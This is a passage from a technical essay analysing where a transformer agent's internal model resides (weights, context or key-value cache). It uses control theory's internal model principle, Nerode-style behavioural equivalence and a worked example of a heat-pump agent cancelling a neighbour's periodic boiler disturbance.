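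This entanglement comes from the standard design. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, built an alternative that encodes each block of text separately and combines the blocks only when it reads them. Deleting a block therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded it, whatever the weights. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the alternative's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, ranged from 4.7 per cent better to 2.8 per cent worse than a comparable transformer's.

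The state of an ordinary transformer therefore depends on what the serving software does when space runs out. If the software shortens the text and recomputes the cache, the shortened text is the state. Pakniyat's equation for the text describes this system. Proposition 3.2 covers only contexts that still fit. GPT-2 numbers positions from the start of the context, so removing the oldest token changes the position of every other token, and this changes every remaining entry in the cache.

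Many systems instead *evict* entries, deleting some keys and values and leaving the rest unchanged. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) describes this as a memory with a fixed number of slots, to which a dropped entry can never return. According to *MomentKV* (2026), eviction methods differ in how they choose entries, but all then spread the model's attention over those that remain. In such a system the retained entries are the state, and rebuilding them would take the full original text and the eviction rule, not just the text for those entries.

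The choice visibly affects the output. Qasim and colleagues found that five eviction methods reproduced only 6 to 28 per cent of the full cache's tokens, even when keeping three quarters of a 512-token context. That measure exaggerates the damage, because one different word early on can cause mismatches in every later comparison, but the systems clearly behave differently.

### Fixed-size states

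Traces of dropped tokens do not last indefinitely. Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, describes small models that predict the rooms of a video game. In two of the designs, each of the four lower layers attends only to the two most recent steps, so the output of those layers depends on the last five steps. Information can move one step forward in each layer, but every such move also takes it up a layer, and eventually there are no layers left. In general, $L$ layers with a window of $w$ tokens reach back over

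$$L(w-1)+1$$

tokens. A 32-layer model that always kept its latest 1,000 entries could in principle respond to something nearly 32,000 tokens back, but no further, unless the model had written the information out as text in the meantime.

A *recurrent* model has no such limit. It keeps a fixed-size set of numbers and overwrites them at every token, with each layer reading its own previous numbers. This is much closer to the integrator, whose running total can last as long as nothing disturbs it. There is little doubt that these numbers are the model's state, but because their size is fixed, they cannot hold a complete record of a text that keeps growing. *Hybrid* models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, so their state consists of the recurrent numbers and the attention layers' cache. The weights and the full text still determine both, though the most recent part of the text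 is generally not enough.

### The smallest state

Pakniyat describes the cache as a "minimal sufficient statistic", which would mean that it keeps nothing unnecessary for predicting the model's future behaviour. The proof shows only that the cache is sufficient, and in general the cache is not minimal.

To find the smallest state, one has to ask which differences between contexts ever make a difference. Two contexts $u$ and $v$ are *behaviourally equivalent* if the model gives the same probabilities after both of them, whatever comes next:

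$$u \equiv v \quad\text{if}\quad p(\cdot \mid uw) = p(\cdot \mid vw)\ \text{ for every continuation } w$$

The minimal state is the class of all contexts equivalent to the current one. This construction comes from automata theory and is named after Anil Nerode. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with strings of 0s and 1s in which a 0 keeps the current state and a 1 switches it.

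The heater's log has the same structure. An ideal model reads the whole log and has to predict only whether the heater is on. The heater is off after both "press wait press" and "wait". Adding "press" to both logs turns it on in both cases. Any continuation leaves the heater in the same state for both logs, so they belong to one class. All possible logs fall into two classes, on and off, so the minimal state is one bit. At one token per word, Llama 3.1 8B would store 196,608 numbers for the first log and 65,536 for the second, so its cache still distinguishes between the two logs.

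The classes also have their own update rule, which they must have to count as a state. If $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same token is added to both, because any continuation of the longer contexts, with that token in front, is a continuation of the shorter ones. The current class and the new token therefore determine the next class. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) carries out the construction for language models that output probabilities.

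Transformers may fail to treat equivalent contexts as the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) measured whether models trained on the board game Othello treated different move sequences as equivalent when they led to the same position. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. These were small, older models, but the results show that training data can determine whether a transformer treats equivalent contexts alike.

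For a general-purpose language model, the definition is so strict that it is almost useless, because hardly any two contexts are equivalent under *every* continuation. A continuation could ask about nearly any detail of the context. If it is "What was the first word of this log?", for example, the correct answer differs between the two heater logs.

The remedy is to restrict the continuations. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (2026) compares two histories only on the continuations that are admissible after both. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) treats histories as equivalent if no agent from a limited class could tell them apart by what it observes afterwards. For the agent that controls a heater, it would be natural to allow only the thermometer readings and settings that can occur. Li and colleagues rely on a similar idea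 in practice. Their method replaces the deleted sentence's entries with learned ones and leaves the contaminated entries unchanged. The resulting cache differs from a recomputed one but gives nearly the same answers in the magic-number test.

No published work appears to apply the internal model principle to such classes, but using them would remove one obstacle to doing so. A constant draught is a single environment state that repeats at every step. The agent's text gets longer with every reading, so no map can send that one environment state to one context. However, if the agent would respond to any future readings in the same way from each of these contexts, they all belong to the same class, and the class does repeat. Classes also resolve the problem of the thermostat with an hour counter, because a counter that never affects the heating is not part of the minimal state. But a class of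 contexts is not stored in any particular place in the machine, so an experimenter who wants to change it has to edit the text or the cache.

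## Where does each part of the model sit in a simple worked case?

No published work appears to apply the internal model principle to a transformer step by step, so the calculation below is original and uses only the definitions already given. The agent is the one from the draughty room, which reads the thermometer every ten minutes and then chooses a new setting. A neighbour's boiler replaces the draught, running on an hourly cycle that pushes the room's temperature up and down. The agent operates a heat pump that can both heat and cool.

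This idealised example assumes that each setting takes full effect by the next reading, the thermometer has no noise, and the software always picks the model's top-scoring token.

### A disturbance with an hourly cycle

Let $d(t)$ be the error that the boiler alone would cause at step $t$, and $u(t)$ the heat pump's effect on the error, so that

$$e(t) = d(t) + u(t)$$

A steady oscillation that advances by an angle $w$ at each step obeys

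$$d(t+1) = c\,d(t) - d(t-1), \qquad c = 2\cos w$$

because $\sin(a+w) + \sin(a-w) = 2\cos w \sin a$. Six readings an hour make $w$ 60 degrees and $c$ exactly 1. The disturbance then runs 0, 0.866, 0.866, 0, −0.866, −0.866 and repeats.

Two consecutive values of $d$ are enough to predict the next, but one is not, since 0.866 is followed once by 0.866 and once by 0. The environment's state is therefore the pair $(d(t-1), d(t))$, which passes through six values in turn, and $c$ is a parameter.

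The context records every error and every action, so the controller can recover the disturbance by subtraction, $d(t) = e(t) - u(t)$. It then predicts the next value and cancels it:

$$u(t+1) = -\big(c\,d(t) - d(t-1)\big)$$

With the heat pump off for the first two readings, the run looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance $d$ | 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 | −0.866 | −0.866 | 0 | 0.866 |
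| Action $u$ | 0 | 0 | −0.866 | 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 | −0.866 |
| Error $e$ | 0 | 0.866 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From step 2 onwards the error is zero and the readings contain no trace of the boiler, yet the actions keep oscillating. Writing the rule in terms of what the context records shows why:

$$u(t+1) = c\,u(t) - u(t-1) - c\,e(t) + e(t-1)$$

When the errors are zero, the last two terms vanish and leave $u(t+1) = c\,u(t) - u(t-1)$. This is the boiler's rule, so the controller is applying the environment's dynamics to its own past outputs.

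The constant $c$ and the rest of the rule are in the weights. The context contains the boiler's *phase* (how far it is through its cycle) and the size of the swing, both of which can be read from the last two actions. At each step, attention would bring the recent numbers to the current position, and the layers would combine them temporarily in the residual stream.

The rule and the two past actions make a model only when combined. The rule fits every oscillation with a one-hour period, so it takes two past actions to identify a particular one. Without a rule, any action could follow −0.866 and 0.

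In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) write a digital controller with its past actions on one side and its measurements on the other. They state that, for a stable loop and a persistent disturbance, the disturbance's effect dies out if and only if the action side contains the disturbance's own rule as a factor. The "only if" part does not hold for plants that already contain that rule. Here the action side is $u(t+1) - c\,u(t) + u(t-1)$, which is exactly the boiler's rule.

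The same method handles several disturbances at once. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) extends the principle to sums of periodic signals of known frequency by replicating their model inside the controller. If the constant draught returned while the boiler was running, the rule at zero error would become

$$u(t+1) = 2u(t) - 2u(t-1) + u(t-2)$$

and the controller would need three past actions from the context instead of two.

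### When the frequency is unknown

Suppose the neighbour changes the boiler to a 50-minute cycle. Then $w$ is 72 degrees and the boiler's constant is 0.618. A controller with $c = 1$ in its weights now predicts wrongly at every step, and the error is

$$e(t+1) = (0.618 - 1)\,d(t)$$

so 38 per cent of the disturbance gets through, however long the agent runs.

The controller can avoid this by calculating the constant from three consecutive values of the disturbance:

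$$c = \frac{d(t) + d(t-2)}{d(t-1)}$$

Substituting this into the earlier rule gives, at zero error,

$$u(t+1) = u(t)\,\frac{u(t) + u(t-2)}{u(t-1)} - u(t-1)$$

The weights no longer contain any constant specific to the boiler, only a procedure that works for any single frequency. The frequency, phase and size of the swing are all in the context. The frequency is part of this controller's state because it differs from run to run and the controller has to get it from its inputs.

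The formula has a practical defect. With the hourly boiler, the disturbance is zero at every third step, and the step after each zero gives 0/0. A safer method is to choose the $c$ that best fits all the values so far, by least squares:

$$c = \frac{\sum_s d(s-1)\,\big(d(s) + d(s-2)\big)}{\sum_s d(s-1)^2}$$

A value of zero then adds nothing to either sum, so it does no harm.

Control engineers have used this approach for a long time. Landau and colleagues call it adaptive *regulation* because the plant is known and only the disturbance's model must be found, whereas in classical adaptive control the plant is unknown and the controller adjusts to it. One of their designs estimates the disturbance's model as it runs and recomputes the controller around it. Another directly adjusts the model inside the controller, using about as many adjustable numbers as the disturbance's rule has constants.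 *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems* (2026) describes an earlier design that updates the internal model's parameters by recursive least squares, which keeps running totals instead of the full history. An agent could do without the running totals, since its context still contains the readings. Whether trained networks infer unknown dynamics in a similar way is an empirical question.

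### When the context records only errors

An agent's context normally includes its own settings, but suppose the software saves space by logging only the thermometer's errors. It keeps the latest $T$ errors, recomputes the cache from them at every step, and gives the model no position counter that advances with time. The weights still contain the correct $c$.

This controller cannot regulate perfectly. If the error stays at zero, the window eventually contains only zeros, and from then on the model receives the same input and produces the same action at every step. But cancelling the boiler's disturbance requires an action that changes. Since the disturbance never takes the same value more than twice in a row, the error can stay at zero for at most $T+2$ consecutive readings.

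The weights and the boiler are the same as before, so the failure comes entirely from the missing actions, which were the only record of the phase once the errors had gone. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) calls the missing property the *explicit internal model property*. A regulator has it if it can generate every control signal that the disturbances may require while the error is identically zero. The agent can generate an oscillation of any size and phase at the boiler's frequency when its context includes actions, but only a constant when it has errors alone.

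If the target allows a small margin, the controller could get around this by deliberately leaving errors of 0.001 or 0.002 to encode the phase, then reading them back from the log. The room's temperature would then serve as its memory, and regulation would be good but not perfect.

A complete log of errors would also help in principle. It would read "0, 0.866, 0, 0, 0" and so on, and the number of zeros since the last visible disturbance would give the phase. The model would only have to count the zeros in sixes, but this is hard for some transformers. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) studied a simplified kind in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. They proved that without position information, such transformers cannot recognise whether a string of identical symbols has even length. A transformer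 that could count in sixes could solve that problem, so these transformers cannot count in sixes either. Adding suitable repeating position signals makes it possible.

Yang and colleagues state that their results do not apply to real transformers, which spread their attention over many positions. Their theory is also the most restrictive of the seven compared in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), so it may well underestimate what real models can do. But averaging attention has a related problem, because every position gets the same average while the input is constant, unless a special token marks the start of the text. The share of attention on that token shrinks as the text grows, which gives the model some information about how much time has passed.

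### When the model has a clock

If position information can reveal the phase, a controller may not need the readings at all. Suppose the boiler always starts its cycle when the agent starts. The weights could then store the whole schedule,

$$u(t) = -\sin(60^\circ \times t)$$

and take $t$ from the position counter. Frequency, phase and the size of the swing are all in the weights, and the only thing that changes is the count. That count is still state in the control theorist's sense. *Trace as State* (2026) includes the current position in a transformer's working state, alongside the keys and values of every layer.

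This is the oscillating version of the fixed setting $u = -3$ for a constant draught. It gives zero error from the first reading, sooner than any controller that has to observe the boiler first. However, it can generate only one signal, so if the boiler starts ten minutes early, the error is as large as with the heat pump off, and if it starts half an hour early, the error is twice that.

The clock may also stop. In Pakniyat's formulation, positions count from the start of the current window, so the newest token always has the same number once the window is full. GPT-2-small has a limit of 1,024 tokens, so at two tokens per step the count stops after 512 steps, or about three and a half days. Many newer models use *rotary embedding*, which *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) describes as rotating each key and query by an angle that depends on its position. Attention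 then depends on the difference between two angles, and therefore on the distance between two tokens. The distance back to a permanent first token would still work as a clock.

The four controllers compare as follows.

| Controller | In the weights | In the context | From the position counter | Can it hold zero error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency | Frequency | Phase and size, in past errors and actions | Nothing about the boiler | Yes |
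| Learned frequency | Method for finding the frequency | Frequency, phase and size | Nothing about the boiler | Yes |
| Errors only | Frequency | Recent errors, which lose the phase at zero error | No counter | No |
| Clock | Frequency, phase and size | Nothing it uses | Time | Yes, if it starts in step with the boiler |

All the controllers except the fixed-frequency and errors-only ones have different contents in their weights, but the three that hold zero error can't be told apart by temperature alone. Changing the boiler would distinguish them. With a 50-minute boiler cycle, both the fixed-frequency controller and the clock fail to hold zero error, while with a boiler that starts early, only the clock fails. The clock also fails if the heat pump changes.

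### A heat pump that is 10 per cent too strong

Francis and Wonham's theorem asks for regulation that continues after small changes in the plant. Suppose each setting now has 10 per cent more effect than before, and nothing informs the agent of this:

$$e(t) = d(t) + 1.1\,u(t)$$

The clock controller takes the same actions as before. Since $u = -d$, the error is $d - 1.1d = -0.1d$. It stays at 10 per cent of the disturbance indefinitely, because no reading affects the next action.

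The fixed-frequency controller uses the same weights as before, including the assumption that $d = e - u$, which is now false. Substituting its rule into the new equation for the error cancels every term in $d$, because the disturbance obeys the rule the controller contains. What remains is

$$e(t+1) = -0.1\,e(t) + 0.1\,e(t-1)$$

Each solution of this equation is a sum of two sequences, one for each root of $z^2 + 0.1z - 0.1 = 0$, and each sequence is multiplied by its root at every step. The roots are about 0.27 and −0.37. Both are smaller than 1 in size, so the error shrinks toward zero. Starting from the first visible disturbance, its values are 0.866, −0.087, 0.095, −0.018, 0.011 and −0.003.

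Once the error is gone, the actions peak at 0.787 instead of 0.866, the right amount for the stronger heat pump. If the agent still computes the disturbance as $e - u$, it also gets 0.787, about 9 per cent too low. So the controller regulates perfectly with a wrong estimate of the disturbance. The estimate has the boiler's frequency and phase right, but its amplitude is that of the action needed to cancel the boiler with this heat pump. An experimenter who searched the model's activations for the true value of $d$ would find a consistently wrong number and might wrongly conclude that the model was poor.

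The tolerance has limits. With a general gain $g$ in place of 1.1, the error obeys

$$e(t+1) = (1-g)\,\big(e(t) - e(t-1)\big)$$

and it dies out for any gain above 0 and below 1.5. At 1.5 one root is −1 and the error can alternate in sign forever. The controller contains the same model of the boiler throughout, but above that gain the loop is unstable and the model is of no use.

The learned-frequency controller also passes if it estimates $c$ from the first three readings, while the heat pump is still off. With the pump off, $e = d$ whatever the gain, so the estimate is correct, and the controller then behaves like the fixed-frequency one. If it recalculates the simple ratio at every step, then at step 4 its own action has distorted the computed disturbance, and the formula divides 0.087 by zero. Least squares avoids that division.

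Passing the gain test shows that readings correct the actions, but not where the frequency comes from. According to *Adaptive Rejection of Periodic Disturbances Acting on Linear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2016), engineers usually divide methods for such disturbances into feedback methods based on the internal model principle and feedforward methods that use an external model or a reference signal correlated with the disturbance. The clock controller is a feedforward method, but feedforward methods can also be adaptive. An agent could take the frequency from its position counter and adjust the size and phase of its actions whenever an error appeared. It would pass the gain test even though part of its model was in the clock. Telling it apart from the fixed-frequency controller would need another intervention, such as shifting the position numbers while leaving the text unchanged.

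### Six states and a cache that only grows

The fixed-frequency controller's key-value cache cannot be a model of the boiler, even though the controller looks like an ideal case for the theorem. Its environment is autonomous, it regulates exactly, and at zero error its next action depends only on its own past actions.

The boiler cycles through its six states every hour. The cache grows by six steps in that time and never returns to an earlier state, because each update only adds to it. The same environment state therefore occurs with a different cache every hour, which breaks the one-to-one match that Assumption 4 requires.

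Replacing Assumption 4 with a milder one would not help. Suppose a model map $\mu$ took the boiler's states onto the cache's states. By the commuting condition, advancing the boiler six steps and then applying $\mu$ must give the same result as applying $\mu$ and then advancing the cache six steps. The boiler returns to its starting state after six steps, so the cache would have to as well. Any model of a six-state cycle must therefore be a cycle itself, with six, three, two or one states. The cache only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, and no such map exists.

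Restricting attention to the newest entries does not always solve the problem. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* explains that some systems store keys after the rotary rotation. In those systems, the same reading produces different cached numbers at different positions.

A map does exist in the other direction. Each cache determines the last two actions, which determine where the boiler is in its cycle, and this correspondence is preserved from one step to the next. Under Baltieri and colleagues' definition, the boiler is therefore a model of the agent's cache. Their Theorem II.13, which does not need Assumption 4, also still holds, but the whole system that the controller models includes the cache, so we learn little about the boiler from it.

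To recover the more familiar claim, one has to merge contexts that are behaviourally equivalent, allowing only readings that can occur in this room. The controller's future actions depend on the past only through the last two computed values of the disturbance. Any two contexts that agree on those values belong to the same class, however long they are. Once the error is zero, only six classes occur, and each leads to the next by

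$$\big(u(t-1),\,u(t)\big) \;\mapsto\; \big(u(t),\;u(t) - u(t-1)\big)$$

Changing the sign of both numbers turns each class into a boiler state and this rule into the boiler's rule. The match is one-to-one, so Assumption 4 holds for the merged system. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses a related kind of merging on a more general problem. It abstracts a transformer to a syntactic semigroup, an algebraic structure in which strings count as one if they are interchangeable in every setting.

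A sliding window can do the merging by itself. If the software keeps only the last $T$ tokens, recomputes the cache and numbers positions within the window, the early readings eventually drop out. The window then contains only zeros and repeating actions, so the text and the cache return to the same state every hour. This removes only differences that did not matter, as long as the window includes the last two errors and actions.

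For the idealised controller, the classes follow from its formula. A trained transformer might respond differently to two contexts that ought to be equivalent, for example because one is much longer. There would then be more than six classes, or no exact match with the boiler's states. Even an exact match doesn't identify the kind of controller. A clock that started in step with the boiler also has six classes, one for each remainder when the step count is divided by six, and these match the boiler's states exactly too. Unlike the clock, though, the fixed-frequency controller eliminates its error when the heat pump is 10 per cent too strong.

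## Can the weights alone be the internal model?

The fixed-frequency controller needed the boiler's frequency, which was in its weights, and the boiler's phase, which was in its context. One could still argue that the weights are the model and the context only supplies its inputs, much as a printed tide table describes the tides no matter what day someone opens it.

### The case for the weights

The argument has three premises: training stores regularities of the world in the weights, the weights retain those regularities between episodes, and removing the weights removes the model's competence.

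The premise that training stores knowledge in the weights is hard to dispute. A model given only the words "Water boils at" must get the number from its weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes ordinary training as compressing a massive amount of data into the weights.

The premise about persistence also holds. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) call knowledge in the context "transient" because a model loses it when the context resets. If the heat-pump agent restarts each morning with an empty log, it still has the boiler's frequency but has to find the phase again.

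As for removal, deleting all the weights would prove nothing, since the model could then no longer read its context either. A fairer test deletes one constant. If $c$ is 0 instead of 1 in the fixed-frequency controller, its action becomes $u(t+1) = d(t-1)$ and the error becomes

$$e(t+1) = d(t+1) + d(t-1) = d(t)$$

The room then swings as widely as it would with the heat pump off. But wiping the past actions from the context also ends perfect regulation, as it did for the errors-only controller. The controller needs both, so we can't determine which of them is the model by removing them.

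### What frozen weights can model

All three premises can be true and the conclusion still fail, because in the internal model principle a model has states that move in step with the environment. Frozen weights don't move. Their update rule is $\theta(t+1) = \theta(t)$, so the commuting condition reduces to

$$\mu(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)) = \mu(x)$$

The model map must give the same value before and after every step of the environment, so it can record only things that never change.

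A transformer's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the map sends every state of the boiler to the same point, and the weights model the boiler only in the trivial sense that any unchanging object does. A more generous reading would compare many transformers, each trained beside a different boiler. Their weights would vary with the boiler's frequency, and a map from boilers to weights would satisfy the condition. But this map ignores the boiler's phase, and training matched the weights to the boiler before the run began, so if the neighbour then changes the boiler, the weights still match the old frequency.

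An internal model in this sense needs both states and a rule for updating them. The weights fix the update rule and its constants, so they are part of any internal model a transformer has. They could be the whole model only if the controller had nothing to keep track of.

### When a controller needs no memory

A fixed setting was enough when the draught and heater didn't change, and a high gain was enough when a small error was acceptable.

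Sometimes the current observation contains everything the controller would otherwise have to remember. Suppose the agent gets a second sensor, attached to the boiler, that displays the present and previous values of the disturbance. The agent can then apply the fixed-frequency rule to the latest reading alone, and the software could delete the rest of the log. The rule is still in the weights, but the agent now reads the phase from the boiler. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a general version of this idea, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model.

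This memoryless policy regulates perfectly, but like the clock controller, it can't correct for a heat pump that is too strong, because its rule doesn't use the thermometer reading. It therefore lacks the robustness that Francis and Wonham's theorem requires.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues offer the best theoretical support for the idea that the weights can be the internal model, although their theorem doesn't mention weights. They ask whether an agent that achieves many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

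The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one in full. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy, a function that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and the agent must achieve each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

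The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a certain setting warms the room by one degree with a probability that the experimenter doesn't know. The agent must try it 50 times, and has to commit in advance either to "at most $k$ successes" or to "more than $k$". If it chooses "more than 34" when $k$ is 34, but "at most 35" when $k$ is 35, its choices put the probability at about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

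$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of one half and a perfect agent, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the bound rises to 0.14. So even a fairly unreliable agent reveals a good model if its goals are deep enough.

The method also worked on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem suggests.

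Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that if an optimal agent pursues only immediate outcomes, nobody can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from its policy. The heat-pump agent is close to this case, since it tries at every step to bring the next error to zero. The room also violates the theorem's assumptions, because the thermometer does not display the boiler's phase and no action changes the size of its swing. In the internal model principle, the model comes from pursuing one goal under many disturbances, while in Richens and colleagues' theorem it comes from pursuing many goals in one environment.

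The model is recovered from the policy, not from the network's activations, so the theorem doesn't show where the model is located. In a transformer, if the context contains only the starting state and the goal, and neither reveals the 0.7, the agent's choice can depend on that number only through the weights. If the context also contains a manual or a long log, the number could come from there.

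The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's transition probabilities, which are constants. It doesn't recover the environment's present state, which an agent with full observation doesn't need to store. They acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their result to partly hidden environments and to less general agents, but other work proved that such agents need memory.

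### Bets that force an agent to remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets to test an agent in environments whose state it can't see directly. A bet specifies some future actions and an event, such as "the heat pump is off for the next step, and the error is then above zero". The agent bets for or against the event, the actions take place, and the agent succeeds if it was right. *Regret* is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. Nayebi assumes only that the average regret is low, and allows the agent to choose at random.

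The theorem on memory compares pairs of histories that end in the same observation but require opposite bets. In the worked example, the error is zero at both step 3 and step 6. If the heat pump then goes off, the next error is −0.866 after one of these steps and 0.866 after the other. An agent that treats the two histories alike must bet the same way on both, so it is certain to be wrong on one of them or, if it bets at random, wrong half the time on average.

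In general, let one history make the event at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ likely and the other make it at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ likely. If $q$ is the chance that the test uses such a pair and the agent's memory fails to distinguish them, then

$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For the boiler, $\gamma$ is one half, and an agent that confuses every pair has an average regret of at least one half. If the odds were only 75 to 25, the minimum would be one third. A memoryless policy is safe when no such pairs occur. The boiler's sensor eliminated them, which made the log unnecessary.

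Nayebi defines memory as any function of the history, $M = f(h)$, through which the policy operates, so this theorem doesn't specify where memory is located either. But it does rule out frozen weights as the memory, because they are the same after every history and so can't distinguish any two histories. The text and the cache both meet the theorem's requirement because they differ between step 3 and step 6. The requirement is easy to meet, since a complete log distinguishes all histories and the theorem doesn't require the model to summarise that log as a compact belief about the boiler.

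Ordinary bets also reveal little about what an agent expects, because the right bet depends only on whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi proves that the same bets can be right in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, one has to let the agent choose between betting on each event and playing a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds.

The theorem's weak point is that the bets are already predictions, so it isn't very surprising that an agent which predicts well must distinguish histories with different futures. A regulator whose only task is to keep a room at 20 °C never has to place a bet. The theorem is most convincing for general agents that people ask many kinds of questions. For the heat-pump agent, the earlier argument that it can't produce a changing action from an unchanging input is more direct.

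### Rewriting the context as a change in the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) shows that a context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change in its weights, so the weights and the context are less clearly separate than they have seemed so far.

Take the newest token in one layer. Let $a$ be the vector that enters the feed-forward part when the model has no other context, and $a + \delta$ the vector that enters when it does. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. The aim is to find a change $M$ to that matrix that makes up for removing the context:

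$$(W+M)\,a = W(a+\delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad Ma = W\delta$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator. The matrix is *rank-one*, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and adding it to $W$ doesn't change $W$'s effect on any vector at right angles to $a$. The formula fails if $a$ is zero.

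In a real transformer, the attention result also bypasses the feed-forward part through the residual stream. The change to $W$ doesn't correct that path, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the bias vector at the end of the layer. The layer's output is then exactly what it would be with the context. The layer above therefore gets the right input, and the same correction works there if its own $a$ isn't zero. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

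*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the gated feed-forward layers of Google's Gemma models, with the further condition that no component of the gated activation is zero.

A context is equivalent to a change in the weights, but the change depends on the token, so no single set of weights can replace the context for every token. Suppose $W$ is just the number 3, and for one token $a = 2$ and the context adds $\delta = 1$. The result with the context is $3 \times 3 = 9$, so the weight without the context has to be 4.5, a change of 1.5. If the next token has $a = 1$ and $\delta = 3$, the result is $3 \times 4 = 12$, so the weight has to be 12, a change of 9.

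Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no fixed weight change can reproduce the effect of a context exactly. But they found good approximations in a one-layer model of linear regression by fitting one change to up to 100 different queries. For the heat-pump agent, even a perfect fit would be out of date ten minutes later, when there is another reading and the boiler is in a different phase.

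The transformer never carries out this rewriting, and calculating $\delta$ requires processing the context first. The rewritten weights also have to change at every token step, in response to the agent's readings and actions. They are no longer parameters in the control theorist's sense, because information that was state in the context is still state when written as a matrix. The equivalence does undermine the assumption that anything called a weight must be a parameter.

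### Moving information from one place to another

Engineers now also move information between these places in working systems. *Context distillation* trains a model without a given context to behave as it would with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same model serves as both teacher and student but only the teacher has the context. In Ye and colleagues' version, the student answers a problem $x$ without the context $c$, and training reduces

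$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y$ is the student's own answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's.

They applied this to lessons that models had written for themselves after earlier attempts at a task. One task was Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The small model Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.3 per cent of games without the lessons, 31.4 per cent with the best set of lessons in its context, and 38.3 per cent after training had moved those lessons into its weights. The difference between the last two figures is only about nine games out of 128, so it may be chance, but the model clearly kept the benefit of the lessons. Training had moved only what stays the same from one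 game to the next, and the context still included a description of the current grid at every step.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) used a similar training objective but left the weights frozen. They created a short key-value cache for a long document and adjusted its keys and values directly by gradient descent. When they trained the cache only to reproduce the text, the model could recite the document perfectly but was bad at answering questions about it. Training the cache on conversations the model had generated about the document solved this, and the cache then matched ordinary in-context performance while using 38.6 times less memory.

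No text produces such a cache, so one can't rebuild it from the tokens and the weights, as one can an ordinary cache. Much like the weights, it stays fixed after training and works in any number of later sessions. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same information in a small trained addition to the weights, the model did worse than with the cache, both on questions about the document and on unrelated tasks.

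*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) divides methods into those that leave knowledge outside the weights and those that use optimisation to move it into them. A trained cache fits neither group because it uses optimisation but doesn't change the weights.

Tandon and colleagues do the opposite and use the weights as short-term memory. Their simplest example is a transformer without attention, which would normally see only the current token. As it reads, it tries to predict each next token and then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss $\ell_t$, which measures how badly it did:

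$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The weights now carry forward the effect of earlier tokens, as the integrator's total carries forward the effect of earlier errors. Once training had prepared its initial weights for these updates, this model predicted short texts almost as well as one with full attention.

Their full system has 3 billion parameters, and its parts change at three speeds. Attention covers the latest 8,000 tokens. Some feed-forward layers in the top quarter of the network update once every 1,000 tokens, and each sits beside another feed-forward layer that stays fixed during use to protect what the model learned in training. If the heat-pump agent used two tokens per step, these layers would update about every three and a half days. That could be often enough to learn that the neighbour had changed the boiler's frequency,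 but the phase would have to come from the recent tokens.

### Does speed of change draw a better line?

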